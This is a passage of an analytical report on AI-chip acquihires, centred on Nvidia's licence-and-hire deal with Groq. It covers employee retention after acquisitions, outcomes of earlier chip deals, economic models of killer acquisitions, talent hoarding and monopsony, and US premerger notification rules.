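Simon Edwards, Groq's finance chief, became chief executive when Jonathan Ross left for Nvidia. Groq still owned its designs and its cloud service but had lost most of its staff. In June 2026 it confirmed that it had raised $650 million to rebuild itself as an inference cloud (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). Disruptive and the hedge fund Infinitum led the round. A company that had just collected well over $13 billion would not normally need more money so soon, so the raise supports the reports that most of the fee went to shareholders.

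Groq raised another $350 million in August at a valuation of $3.5 billion, about half its valuation before the deal. According to 中财网's *Groq获3.5亿美元融资转型AI云服务 估值35亿* (2026), Groq denies that its value fell and describes the figure as the starting price of a different business. That description is fair, because Groq has moved from developing LPUs to running a cloud service, mainly on Nvidia's GPU systems. It has 13 data centres on several continents and plans to expand their power capacity from 54 megawatts to more than 200 by 2027.

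Some of that capacity will come from LPX, so Groq will be buying machines from Nvidia that contain a descendant of its own chip. Other cloud companies can buy them too, starting with Nebius. Groq therefore loses its advantage as the main place where developers can use LPUs and will have to compete on price, reliability and additional services.

Nvidia may also own part of Groq. *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia joined the August round, whereas *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (PYMNTS, 2026) calls its participation planned. Neither gives the size of any stake. The entire round was worth 10% of the company, and Disruptive led it, so any stake Nvidia bought in it should be smaller. Nvidia's influence as Groq's main supplier probably matters more than a holding of that size.

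### What the accounts prove about motive

Groq's existing sales were not the reason for the price, and Nvidia considered the deal's effect on its results too small to report separately. Judging by the accounts, most of the money was probably not for finished technology either, even allowing for the weakness of the cost method.

Nvidia's accounts can't show whether it wanted the team for its future work or to remove a competitor. One buyer might expect the engineers' future chips to earn $14.4 billion, while another might expect $8 billion from the chips and $6.4 billion from no longer facing the team as a rival. If both pay $16.9 billion and value the technology at $2.5 billion, they record the same goodwill. The word "workforce" in Nvidia's note fits either case, because hiring a team gives the buyer its work and also keeps that work from everyone else.

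Nvidia's behaviour since the deal is strong evidence that it wanted Groq's technology and the people to work on it. It had a product in full production within eight months, whereas a company that only wanted to eliminate Groq could have left the designs unused.

But removing a rival could also have been worth a great deal to Nvidia. Senators Warren and Blumenthal called Groq "an emerging competitive threat". Groq had little revenue, but Nvidia's profits are so large that even a small threat to them is expensive. One per cent of Nvidia's gross profit in the year of the deal was $1.5 billion, so protecting that much every year would cover the $14.4 billion of goodwill in less than ten years, before discounting. A competitor could do that much damage without winning many customers, because cutting prices by 1% to keep customers from leaving would have cost Nvidia about $2.2 billion a year.

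Groq may still license its designs to AMD or anyone else, so any protection Nvidia gains from competition must come mainly from the hiring. Few people remain at Groq who could help another licensee develop the chip. Groq's change of business also reduces competition, although it might have stopped designing chips anyway if its money had run out.

Nvidia's internal forecasts from December 2025 would be better evidence of its motive than its accounts. If Nvidia expected LPX and later chips to earn back the $17 billion by themselves, the price makes sense without any benefit from removing a rival. If the forecasts fell well short of that, or included sales that Nvidia would have expected to lose to an independent Groq, the case for a defensive motive would be much stronger.

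## What happens to the team, the technology and the company left behind

Nvidia paid for Groq's engineers as well as its designs. The value a buyer gets from such a deal depends on how long the engineers stay and what it has them build. The Groq deal is only a year old, but researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of employees after earlier start-up acquisitions, and several chip deals are at least five years old.

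### How many acquired employees leave

When companies bought high-tech start-ups between 1990 and 2011, 34% of the acquired employees left within a year, compared with 12% of people who took ordinary jobs with the same buyers. The gap then narrowed, and over three years acquired employees were about 15% more likely to leave. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) used US Census records to compare 230,000 employees of 3,700 acquired start-ups with 1.6 million people who joined the same buyers in the same year, matching individuals on earnings, age and gender.

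These figures leave out founders and the earliest employees. They also leave out the roughly 10% of staff who never worked for the buyer or left almost at once, so they understate how much of a start-up's workforce leaves. Census records don't show people's occupations or whether they resigned or lost their jobs. Kim found two signs that mass dismissals were not the main cause of departures. Acquired employees who left were not much more likely than other leavers to become unemployed. Departures were also no higher at start-ups with patents, although they would have been if buyers had kept the technology and dismissed the staff.

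*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) uses more than 30 million résumés to study two decades of purchases of venture-backed companies. It matches each acquired employee with a similar person whom the same buyer had hired directly. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?*, Stuart explained that such a pair might both have a computer science degree from a leading university and 12 years' experience in the same kind of programming job. The acquired employees again left at a much higher rate. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in executive, technical and sales roles. This is a problem for chip companies, which most want to keep their senior architects and compiler engineers.

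A more recent study, *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025), traced the staff of 606 start-ups bought since 2005 by eight technology companies, including some of the largest buyers in the chip industry. Almost 40% of the staff left within a year and more than half within three. The first-year figure is higher than Kim's, partly because it includes people who never received an offer from the buyer. The table shows the results for four buyers of chip start-ups. The last column compares acquired staff with the buyer's existing employees who had started their jobs in the same year.

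| Buyer | Start-ups bought | Staff remaining after three years | After five years | Gap with existing employees at three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 126 | 56% | 49% | 19 points |
| Qualcomm | 44 | 54% | 40% | 27 points |
| Amazon | 103 | 50% | 39% | 23 points |
| Intel | 97 | 47% | 38% | 16 points |

These averages cover every kind of start-up, most of them software companies, and the résumés are only as accurate as people's LinkedIn profiles.

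### Why they leave sooner than other new hires

Founders and investors usually negotiate a sale in private, and the other employees find out when it is done. Someone who turned down large companies to work at a start-up may then end up working for one. A former start-up employee told Kim that the buyer's processes, language and rules took months to learn. People who apply to a large company may dislike its bureaucracy just as much, but they had a chance to consider it before joining.

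Kim tested this explanation by looking at where each company's earlier leavers had gone. If many had joined other young firms, the company probably attracted people who like start-ups. Kim counted a mismatch when a person's old employer had a higher share of such leavers than the buyer. With a mismatch, the extra departures among acquired staff were about 50% higher in the first year and 140% higher by the third. Mismatches were about as common among ordinary hires, but made almost no difference to how long they stayed. This is good evidence that choice matters, although people who choose an employer may also differ in ways the records don't capture.

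Fit can also be specific to one person and one company. In *Human Capital in Context*, Choi and Milone (2026) trained a model on the careers of 101 million workers to estimate how well any worker would suit any firm, based on how long similar jobs had lasted. Across 1,334 acquisitions, buyers recorded a larger share of the price as goodwill when the model estimated that the start-up's staff would suit the buyer better than they had suited the start-up. Goodwill also includes overpayment and expected savings, so this is only indirect evidence that buyers pay for fit. Taalas's three founders, all former AMD employees, may suit AMD well, but they have also chosen to leave it once before.

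Chip engineers may be especially likely to leave if the buyer changes its plans for the technology. Loh, Khashabi and Kretschmer argue in *Skill Disruption and Post-Acquisition Employee Exit* that an acquisition makes employees less productive when it takes them away from the work that used their skills, and expect this to affect specialists more than generalists. For example, an engineer who has spent five years on a compiler for one unusual chip has little reason to stay if the buyer cancels that chip.

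Licence-and-hire deals should bring in fewer unwilling recruits than full purchases, because the buyer makes individual offers and each person can refuse. But refusing may mean staying at a company that has just lost its leaders and most of its research staff. These deals are too recent for a long-term comparison with full purchases.

### How far retention pay helps

Buyers commonly spread share awards over three or four years, yet more than half of acquired staff have left within three. Some of them never received a large award. Those who did have less to lose by leaving after each payment. An engineer due $4 million in equal parts over four years would give up all of it by leaving on the first day, but only $1 million by leaving after three years, and a rival could offer her that much as a signing bonus.

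The timing of departures suggests that retention pay keeps the best-paid people from leaving for about a year. High earners usually stay longer than their colleagues, but Kim found that among acquired staff, the top quarter of earners were more likely to leave. This difference appeared only from the second year. Kim suggests they were waiting for their first share payment, but could not check this against their contracts.

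How the buyer treats the team also matters. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), a later version of this research, found a smaller gap between acquired staff and ordinary hires when the founders stayed, when the buyer kept the start-up as a separate unit, and among people who had worked there longer. In the 2020 study, buyers did not get better at avoiding mismatches with experience, but each earlier purchase by the same buyer reduced departures after a mismatch by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 60%.

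Some of the people who leave become competitors. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2022) found that a purchase substantially raises the rate at which a start-up's employees start their own companies. Others take what they know to existing firms. Ederer and colleagues found that inventors elsewhere cited a start-up's patents more often after its sale, and the increase was smaller when more of its staff stayed with the buyer.

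### Five chip deals old enough to judge

Apple, Amazon, Intel and Qualcomm all bought chip start-ups long enough ago to show results.

| Deal | Price | What shipped | What happened to the team | What happened to the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P.A. Semi, Apple, 2008 | $278 million | Apple's processors for phones, tablets and later Macs | Several leaders left within two years; many engineers stayed | Apple dropped it |
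| Annapurna Labs, Amazon, 2015 | About $350 million, reported | Networking chips, general processors and AI accelerators for Amazon's cloud | A co-founder was still helping to lead it in 2024 | Amazon developed it further |
| Nervana, Intel, 2016 | About $400 million, reported | A few AI chips for early customers | Its chief executive left in 2020 | Intel cancelled it |
| Habana Labs, Intel, 2019 | About $2 billion | Three generations of the Gaudi AI chip | Intel enlarged it at first | It lasted three generations but won few customers |
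| Nuvia, Qualcomm, 2021 | $1.4 billion | Processors for laptops and phones | Its chief executive was still at Qualcomm in late 2024 | The processor core survived, in a different product |

P.A. Semi is a standard example of a successful acquihire, but Apple lost some of the team's leaders early. P.A. Semi had about 150 engineers and sold a low-power processor that could not run iPhone software. Apple discontinued that product and put the team to work on chips for its own devices. Clarke (2010) reports in *Design team execs left Apple to form startup* that several of the designers had left to form a start-up by February 2010, as Apple was introducing the iPad and its A4 chip.

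Some of P.A. Semi's employees left Apple and founded a start-up called Agnilux. Fortune (2010) reported that many of P.A. Semi's top employees had been upset about the price of the share options Apple gave them. Options priced too high give employees little reason to stay. MacRumors' *Google Purchases Startup Linked to Apple's P.A. Semi Chip Division* (2010) reported that the founders funded Agnilux with their proceeds from the sale to Apple, so the acquisition helped pay for the departure of people Apple had wanted. Google bought Agnilux in April 2010, two years after Apple bought P.A. Semi, and these people moved to a competitor.

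Many of P.A. Semi's chip developers stayed, and Apple hired many more. Apple's A4 chip still used a processor core from the British designer Arm. The first core that Apple designed itself appeared in the iPhone 5 in 2012, more than four years after the purchase. In 2020, Apple began to replace the Intel processors in its Macs with its own.

Amazon was already working with Annapurna Labs when it bought the company. Annapurna's first chips for Amazon took over networking and storage work from the servers' main processors. The same group then designed Graviton, a general-purpose processor that Amazon announced in 2018, and the AI accelerators Inferentia and Trainium. Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars, became a major user of Trainium.

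Intel made Nervana's chief executive, Naveen Rao, head of its AI products and promised a chip for 2017, but that version never went on general sale. Intel presented finished chips in November 2019, bought Habana a month later, and soon gave up Nervana's design for training AI models. Rao left, co-founded the AI software company MosaicML, and sold it to Databricks for $1.3 billion in 2023. He then started Unconventional AI, which bought NeuReality in October 2026.

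Habana had working chips when Intel bought it, and Amazon offered Habana's Gaudi chip to cloud customers in 2021. Intel expected $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024 but missed that target. Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, partly blamed software that was hard to use. Intel was also developing data-centre GPUs and planned to merge the two lines in Falcon Shores, the chip it cancelled in January 2025. Anyone who wrote software for Gaudi therefore knew they would probably have to adapt it again within a few years.

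Nuvia's founders had designed processors at Apple and were working on one for servers. Qualcomm redirected them to chips for laptops and then for phones. Laptops with Nuvia's core went on sale in June 2024 and phones followed, despite Arm's lawsuit, but the server chip did not appear in those years.

### What separated the successes from the failures

These five deals are a selected sample. The four buyers made 370 purchases in the data that Ederer and colleagues compiled. People remember the deals that changed an industry or wasted a fortune, and rarely write about teams that a buyer broke up after two years. The five deals can suggest explanations, but they are too few and too unusual to test them.

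Staff departures probably don't explain why some acquisitions did better than others. Intel kept 47% of acquired staff for three years and Amazon kept 50%, a small difference compared with how much more successful Amazon's Graviton chips were than Intel's Gaudi. These figures are averages over many deals, and who stays matters more than how many. Still, Apple succeeded after losing several of P.A. Semi's leaders, and Intel failed with Habana after adding staff.

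Apple and Amazon had an advantage over Intel because they used the chips themselves. Apple could put a new processor into millions of phones without persuading another company to buy it. Amazon could install Annapurna's chips in its own servers and learn from any faults. Intel had to sell to cloud companies, several of which were designing their own accelerators. Qualcomm also sells to other companies, but it could replace an older core in products that phone makers were already buying.

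A stable plan also seems to have helped. Apple took over four years to ship its own core, Amazon nearly four to announce Graviton, and Qualcomm more than three to get Nuvia's core into laptops. Intel abandoned Nervana's main chip after three and a half years. That may have been the right decision, since Habana already had a competing product and Intel said it had consulted customers. But buying a second team to replace the first meant starting again with customers and software. A three- or four-year retention plan also runs out at about the time the first product arrives, so the buyer has to give people another reason to stay for the second.

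For AI chips, the most important explanation is software. Engineers at P.A. Semi and Nuvia worked on general-purpose processors, for which Apple, Microsoft and others already had operating systems and programming tools. Intel's two failures were AI accelerators, and each needed its own software. Amazon saw the same difference between two chips designed by the same group. Many Linux programs need little change to run on Graviton, but customers have to adapt their AI models to Trainium, which took longer to find large outside users. The best-known successes may therefore make buying an AI chip team look safer than it is.

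Nvidia is in a better position with Groq's technology than Intel was with Nervana's. It sells the Groq 3 LPX as an addition to its GPUs, under one product plan, and it has far more software engineers than Groq had. AMD has a harder task with Taalas, because it has to persuade customers to commit to a chip that runs only one model.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI after their deals

Groq gave up developing chips after its deal with Nvidia and now runs a cloud service. Three of the AI model companies that made similar deals in 2024 also gave up the expensive work of building ever larger models.

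Inflection AI appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, after its founders joined Microsoft. It kept its chatbot, Pi, but turned to selling AI systems to businesses and bought several small software companies. White said in late 2024 that Inflection would no longer try to compete with the largest laboratories on new models. In October 2024 it introduced a business product that ran on Intel's Gaudi 3, a chip that had few customers. The former Inflection staff helped Microsoft build its own models, the first of which it released in August 2025.

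Adept almost disappeared after most of its team went to Amazon, where they worked on an agent that can operate a web browser. Adept said in 2024 that it would continue with software agents for businesses, but *The Acqui-Hire Map* found only four remaining employees on LinkedIn. Such a count can miss people, but a group of about that size probably could not have developed Adept's models further.

Character.AI kept most of its staff and a product with about 20 million monthly users in 2025, and it relied increasingly on other companies' models. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini models. Several families sued Character.AI over the deaths of children or other harm to them, and in late 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the wrongful death case, according to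 *The Acqui-Hire Map*.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, said the service would keep running and the accounts and data of users under 18 would not move to the buyer. Google's deal had reportedly valued the company at $2.5 billion, and the winning bid was just over 1% of that.

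Two of the best-known lawsuits against Character.AI concern deaths in November 2023 and February 2024, when the founders still ran the company. Google's hiring deal came in August 2024, so *The Acqui-Hire Map* oversimplifies when it blames the deal directly for Character.AI's safety failures, on the grounds that nobody took responsibility after the founders left. Losing leading researchers may have made Character.AI's product harder to fix and the company harder to finance, but lawsuits and the loss of teenage users would have hurt any chatbot company.

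The employees who stayed after the 2024 deal reportedly became the majority owners. Their shares are probably worth little or nothing now that the company is bankrupt, because creditors are paid before shareholders. The investors had already taken their money in 2024, so the remaining employees bore the risk that the company would fail.

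## When an acquihire harms competition and when it helps

A start-up's customers can lose out in an acquihire even if the buyer makes excellent use of the team. Apple stopped selling P.A. Semi's processor after it bought the company, and Untether AI's customers lost their supplier when AMD hired its engineers. Whether competition suffers depends on what would have happened without the deal. If the start-up was about to close, its product would have disappeared anyway, but a start-up that grew into a serious rival would have brought customers lower prices and better chips.

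Economists can't observe what would have happened without an acquihire, so they rely on models and on averages over many deals. *Acquihires in the Technology Sector* (Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues, 2025) reviews four concerns, each of which would leave different evidence: the buyer may shut down a future competitor, keep engineers from companies that would use them better, hold down their pay, or make investors less willing to fund new start-ups.

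### What a deal can add

A chip team that joins a large company gets money for a second tape-out, production slots at the factory, more software engineers, and customers who already buy from its new employer. Groq, for example, had been short of capacity, but Nvidia soon had its design in full production. In software, the start-up behind the Android phone system had fewer than ten employees and was close to shutting down when Google bought it, according to Caminade and colleagues.

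A deal can also preserve knowledge that would be lost if a bankruptcy split up the team. Without a deal, Untether's engineers would probably have found jobs one by one. But a rescue counts in the buyer's favour only if no other available buyer would have harmed competition less. Meta was also talking to Untether, and because Meta buys AI chips rather than selling them, a deal with it would have removed only Untether from the market.

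The prospect of a sale also helps start-ups raise money. Most of them fail, so investors need a few good sales to make up for the losses. *The new "exit," how policy choices led us here*, by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, adds that investors put their proceeds into new companies and employees use theirs to found companies of their own. Naveen Rao, for example, founded new companies after selling Nervana to Intel.

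### Buying a rival to shut it down

In a killer acquisition, the buyer wants to stop a product that would have competed with its own. Suppose that a new drug would cost $30 million to develop and earn $100 million, $80 million of it at the expense of an existing drug. A start-up would develop it and make $70 million. If the owner of the existing drug bought the project, it would shelve it, because spending the $30 million would add only $20 million to its income. But it would pay up to $80 million for the project, because it would lose that much if the start-up developed the drug. Any price between $70 million and $80 million would therefore benefit both companies, and patients would never get the drug.

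*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) describes how Questcor, which had an American monopoly on a type of hormone drug that treats infantile spasms, acquired the American rights to develop a competing drug, Synacthen, in 2013. Questcor did not develop it. The case is relevant to licence-and-hire deals because Questcor did this without needing to buy a whole company.

To find out how common such purchases are, the three economists followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies and checked whether each project was still progressing after it changed owners. They called a purchase overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. In a given year, about 17.5% of the other acquired projects showed some development, compared with 13.4% of the overlapping ones.

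The estimate of killer acquisitions comes from that gap. Suppose that some overlapping purchases are killers, with no chance of further development, and the rest continue at the normal rate of 17.5%. Killers would then have to make up 23.4% of overlapping purchases to bring the average down to 13.4%. Overlapping projects were 22.7% of all acquired projects, so killers would be 5.3% of the total. If the normal rate is instead 19.9%, the rate for projects that nobody bought, the result is 7.4%. The estimated range is therefore 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in the drug industry, or 46 to 63 a year.

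Other results support this interpretation. Development dropped mainly where few competing drugs existed and where the buyer's own patent had a long time to run, so the buyer had more to protect. Overlapping projects had been progressing normally before the sale, so buyers were probably not acquiring projects that were already failing. The buyers also did not seem to want the staff, since only 22% of the start-ups' inventors ended up working for them.

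That last result is one reason the percentages don't apply to chips. About 90% of Groq's employees reportedly moved to Nvidia. When a buyer wants the staff, it may drop their old product simply because it has better work for them, as Apple did with P.A. Semi. Chip companies also don't have to announce when they start or cancel a design, so nobody could assemble a similar record of projects. Overlap between products is harder to define too. Groq sold its processor as an alternative to GPUs, while Nvidia sells a version of it to work alongside them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that weaker patents, the importance of keeping staff, and scarce data make other technology industries harder to study.

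The closest evidence for chip companies comes from Ederer and colleagues' patent data. If killer acquisitions were common, invention in a start-up's field should fall after its sale. Patenting in the affected fields generally kept rising, although in fields with no further purchases it declined relative to other fields. The researchers conclude that most buyers wanted technology that complemented their own, but they don't rule out individual killer acquisitions. Patent counts are a rough measure of competition, because a field can produce more patents while fewer companies sell competing products.

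The same study shows that in 167 of 177 cases, Intel already held patents in a technical field when it made its first purchase there. The same was true of Qualcomm in 123 of 133 cases. The overlap that a killer acquisition requires is therefore normal in the chip industry, but we would also expect overlap when a buyer wants engineers whose work it understands.

Shelving a start-up's design raises the suspicion that the buyer wanted to remove a competitor if the design was close to tape-out, the buyer sells a profitable chip to the same customers, and the engineers move to unrelated work. Leaving a licence unused would raise the same suspicion. Intel's cancellation of Nervana's chip doesn't fit this pattern well, because Intel had few AI accelerator sales to protect and replaced the design with Habana's. AMD's deal with Untether doesn't fit well either, because AMD took no rights to Untether's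 designs, so it could not stop anyone else from buying them, and Untether had already failed to raise money.

Nvidia has put Groq's design into production, so the deal was not a killer acquisition in the strict sense. However, *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) notes that some economists and lawyers also use the term for buying a competitor to remove the pressure it exerts, whatever happens to its product. The Groq deal may fit this looser definition, because customers can no longer buy new LPUs from an independent designer. Settling the question would require Groq's plans and finances from late 2025 and evidence of whether large customers had used its offers to get better terms from Nvidia. The US Justice Department could obtain such documents. It is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny of the deal, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI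 startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

### Hiring engineers to keep them from a rival

Talent hoarding can do harm even when the start-up would never have competed with the buyer. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) models a start-up and two equal companies that compete with each other in a different market. Whichever company hires the start-up's team becomes more efficient and takes profit from its competitor, and the start-up's product disappears.

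Either company might buy a team it can't use well to stop the other from getting it. Suppose the team is worth $10 million at its start-up and $6 million at either company, and each company would lose $7 million if the other got it. A company that expects its competitor to buy the team will pay up to $13 million, because it would gain $6 million instead of losing $7 million. The start-up's owners will accept anything above $10 million, so the team moves and the value of its work falls by $4 million.

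If the two companies bid against each other, the price can rise to $13 million. The winner then pays $13 million for a team worth $6 million to it and ends up $7 million worse off, the same as the loser. Only the start-up's owners gain, and both companies would have been better off if neither had bought the team. A high bid can therefore reflect fear that a competitor will get the team rather than anything the buyer expects the team to produce.

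This fear can be self-fulfilling. If each company knew that the other would stay away, neither would pay $10 million for a team worth $6 million to it. Benkert and colleagues' main model avoids this circularity by having the companies move in turn. The team may suit a company well or badly, and each company knows only its own fit. The first company makes an offer, and if the start-up's owner refuses, the second may make one. A badly suited second company never bids, because no competitor can bid after it. The first company therefore has to worry only about a well-suited competitor, for which the team would be worth more than $10 million.

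A well-suited first company always buys. A badly suited one buys if

*chance that the competitor is well suited ≥ (price − gain from the team) ÷ loss if the competitor gets it.*

With the same figures, the right-hand side is (10 − 6) ÷ 7, or 57%. If the competitor is at least that likely to be a good fit, a company that would waste the team's abilities buys the start-up anyway. If the companies don't know whether they are first or second, both may buy regardless of fit, as in the simpler example.

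Hoarding affects people more than technology because a company can't own its employees. A badly suited buyer can sell or license a chip design to a competitor that would use it better, and both can profit, but it can't sell the engineers. In the model, valuable technology can make hoarding more likely, because the buyer can recover part of the price by reselling the designs and still keep the people.

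Banning acquihires would not always help customers. Suppose customers lose $8 million when the start-up's product disappears, but gain $10 million if a well-suited company hires the team and $2 million if a badly suited one does. When the chance of a good fit is below the 57% threshold, only well-suited companies buy, so customers gain a net $2 million from each deal. Above the threshold, the first company always buys, and customers lose on average until the chance reaches 75%. A ban would help only between 57% and 75%, and a competition authority would find it very hard to estimate the chance for a particular deal.

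In Benkert and colleagues' model, hoarding is most likely when a dominant company faces a challenger, because the dominant company has more profit to lose. Nvidia and AMD are in roughly that position. The model leaves out another reason to hoard. Cestone notes in *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power Discussion* that a company may want exclusive access to skilled staff to keep new competitors out.

Other features of the Groq deal fit the model badly. The model works best for young start-ups that one buyer discovers before the others, whereas everyone in the industry knew about Groq. Hoarding is also less likely when several companies can bid, the start-up can bargain for a high price, and there are many competitors. Large cloud companies that design their own chips want these engineers too. Caminade and colleagues doubt that companies in a fast-moving field could keep skilled people without giving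 them good work, and more than half of acquired staff do leave within three years. But three years may be long enough to harm competition, because a competitor that has to wait that long for a compiler team could miss a whole generation of chips.

In their paper, Benkert and colleagues call the case for stricter review an open question. In a later article for regulators, *Acquihires* (PYMNTS, 2025), they say AI deals deserve closer scrutiny because elite technical teams are scarce.

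The clearest sign of hoarding would be a buyer that outbid a competitor for a team and then gave the team little to do. Scattering the engineers across unrelated projects or laying them off once the competitor lost interest would also suggest hoarding. Internal documents might show which company the buyer feared would get the team, or that the team's expected work could not justify the price. None of this evidence is public for any AI chip deal. Nvidia has given at least some of Groq's engineers important work, which counts against hoarding, but it hired most of the company and hasn't said what all of those employees are doing.

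Minority investments need the same scrutiny. In another version of the model, a company buys a stake in the start-up that lets it block a sale to the company's competitor, which can be cheaper than hiring the team. This works only if the stake comes with some blocking power, so for Nvidia's planned investment in d-Matrix, the shareholders' agreement would be more informative than the size of the stake.

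### Holding down engineers' pay

A buyer that wants only a start-up's engineers could offer them jobs without paying the start-up's shareholders. In *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke (2024) argue that it buys the start-up because the start-up is its main competitor for those engineers, and the purchase stops the two firms from bidding against each other. This gives the buyer control over the engineers' pay, known as monopsony power, the labour-market equivalent of a monopoly.

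Suppose an engineer produces $3 million a year at a start-up and would produce $3.5 million at a large company. She would accept a salary of $1 million, and she likes the start-up enough to take $1 million less to stay there. No other employer has much use for her specialty.

| | The company tries to hire her directly | The company buys the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Where she works | Start-up | Large company |
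| Her salary | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| What working at the start-up is worth to her | $1 million | Nothing |
| Start-up owners' profit or sale price | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Large company's profit | Nothing | $0.5 million |
| **Total** | **$4 million** | **$3.5 million** |

If the company tries to hire the engineer directly, it can offer up to $3.5 million, but the start-up can keep her for $2.5 million. If the company buys the start-up instead, it pays the owners the $2 million profit they would have made by employing her at $1 million. It then pays her the same $1 million, because nobody else is bidding for her. The owners and the company gain $2 million between them, but the engineer loses $2.5 million, so the deal destroys $0.5 million of value. She is worse off than if the company had never shown interest, because she has lost the job she liked and her pay hasn't risen.

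In a broader version of the model, a deal can be wasteful even if the employee has no preference for the start-up. The large company can threaten to bid for her if the owners refuse to sell. Such a bid would raise her salary and reduce the owners' profit, so they accept a low price.

The usual objection to this theory is that AI specialists are extremely well paid, but high pay does not disprove it, because the engineer in the example could earn $1 million and still earn $1.5 million less than she would have with competition. Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* reports an economist's comment that the theory fits poorly with complaints about how high that pay is. Caminade and colleagues cite findings by the European Commission and Japan's competition authority that AI specialists have many possible employers, and Bar-Isaac and colleagues agree that competition among buyers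 weakens the effect.

Losing a potential employer hurts some chip engineers more than others. Dozens of companies can employ someone who verifies ordinary circuits, but few need an expert on Groq's compiler. Those experts have one fewer potential employer now that Groq no longer develops chips. But Nvidia does not seem to be trying to underpay them, since it offered generous terms for their unvested shares. In licence-and-hire deals generally, engineers can refuse to move, so the buyer has to offer them enough to accept.

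The best evidence of buyer power would come from comparing the pay, including share awards, of engineers who arrived through a deal with that of equally experienced people the same buyer hired individually. A clause forbidding the start-up to rehire its former staff would also suggest buyer power. Rival bids help to distinguish buyer power from hoarding, because a company hoards a team that someone else might take, but it can hold down pay only if few others want the team. Both AMD and Meta were interested in Untether, so buyer power is an unlikely explanation for AMD's deal.

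### Whether buyouts encourage new start-ups

Even a purchase that removes a competitor could do some good by encouraging other people to found companies in the hope of a similar sale, which economists call entry for buyout. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this works only if founders receive part of what the buyer gains. The extra start-ups must also be worth more to customers than the competition those customers lose. The researchers can't measure whether the benefit outweighs the harm, but they doubt that allowing killer acquisitions is the best way to promote invention.

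The jump in SambaNova's valuation after Nvidia's deal with Groq fits the idea that such deals attract investors. But the investors' money went to an existing company, at a time when demand for inference was rising anyway. Better evidence would be a larger increase in new start-ups in the chip industry after December 2025 than in fields with similar growth in demand but no such deals.

Buyouts may also influence what founders build. Cunningham and colleagues worry that killer acquisitions encourage close copies of existing drugs, because those threaten the buyer most. A chip company that wants to remove competition will likewise pay most for a chip that could replace its own, but one that wants to improve its range will pay for a chip that works alongside its own. If Nvidia is the most likely buyer and wants additions to its GPUs, fewer start-ups may try to replace GPUs. Evidence of this would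 include founders naming Nvidia as the expected buyer in presentations to investors, or start-ups giving up independent designs for ones that depend on Nvidia's hardware.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that licence-and-hire deals could also deprive venture capital funds of the few very large gains they depend on, leaving less money for small companies. The evidence so far gives this limited support. *No Exit*, a legal paper by Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein that Caminade and colleagues summarise, argues that investors did well from the deals for Inflection, Character.AI and Scale AI, a data company whose leaders Meta hired in 2025. Groq's investors also did well. Investors in Prompt AI, whose team Apple hired in 2025, reportedly did not recover all their money, but Graphcore's investors lost money too, in an ordinary acquisition. Investors' returns seem to have depended more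 on how much the buyer wanted the start-up than on the type of deal.

*No Exit* also warns that investors may withdraw if regulators restrict these deals, particularly if ordinary acquisitions remain difficult. That risk is real for a start-up that needs hundreds of millions of dollars before it can sell a chip. But it is a weaker reason to let the market leader make every purchase, because a start-up with several possible buyers can still find another if the authorities block the largest one.

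Acquihires may give ordinary employees more reason than investors to avoid start-ups. Caminade and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to how acquihires affect people's willingness to join start-ups. If engineers come to expect the treatment that Windsurf's remaining staff first faced, they will ask for higher salaries in place of shares, which would be particularly hard on chip start-ups with nothing to sell yet.

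## How United States merger law treats these deals

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans any acquisition that may substantially reduce competition, whatever its size and whether or not the companies reported it. Companies usually do not have to report licence-and-hire deals. These deals can still be illegal, but the agencies have to learn about them in some other way, and by then the engineers may already have changed employers.

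### The premerger test

A company has to notify only if it is acquiring voting shares or assets worth enough to meet the size threshold and no exemption applies. The threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. Each deal is subject to the threshold in force on the day it closes, as Lowenstein's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* points out, so the $126.4 million threshold applied to Nvidia's deal with Groq. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, one company must generally also have sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. A start-up with hardly any sales can reach $26.8 million in assets with money from its investors.

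The exemptions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) include ordinary purchases of goods, shares bought solely as an investment, and some purchases of foreign companies. The table shows how the test applies to four deals.

| Deal | Shares or assets? | Above the threshold? | Duty to notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD and Taalas | Yes, all the shares | Yes, about $2.9 billion | Yes, unless the exemption for foreign companies applies |
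| AMD and Untether AI | No, only hiring | No, reportedly under $100 million | No |
| Nvidia and Groq | No, in the FTC staff's view | Yes, $17 billion | No, in the FTC staff's view |
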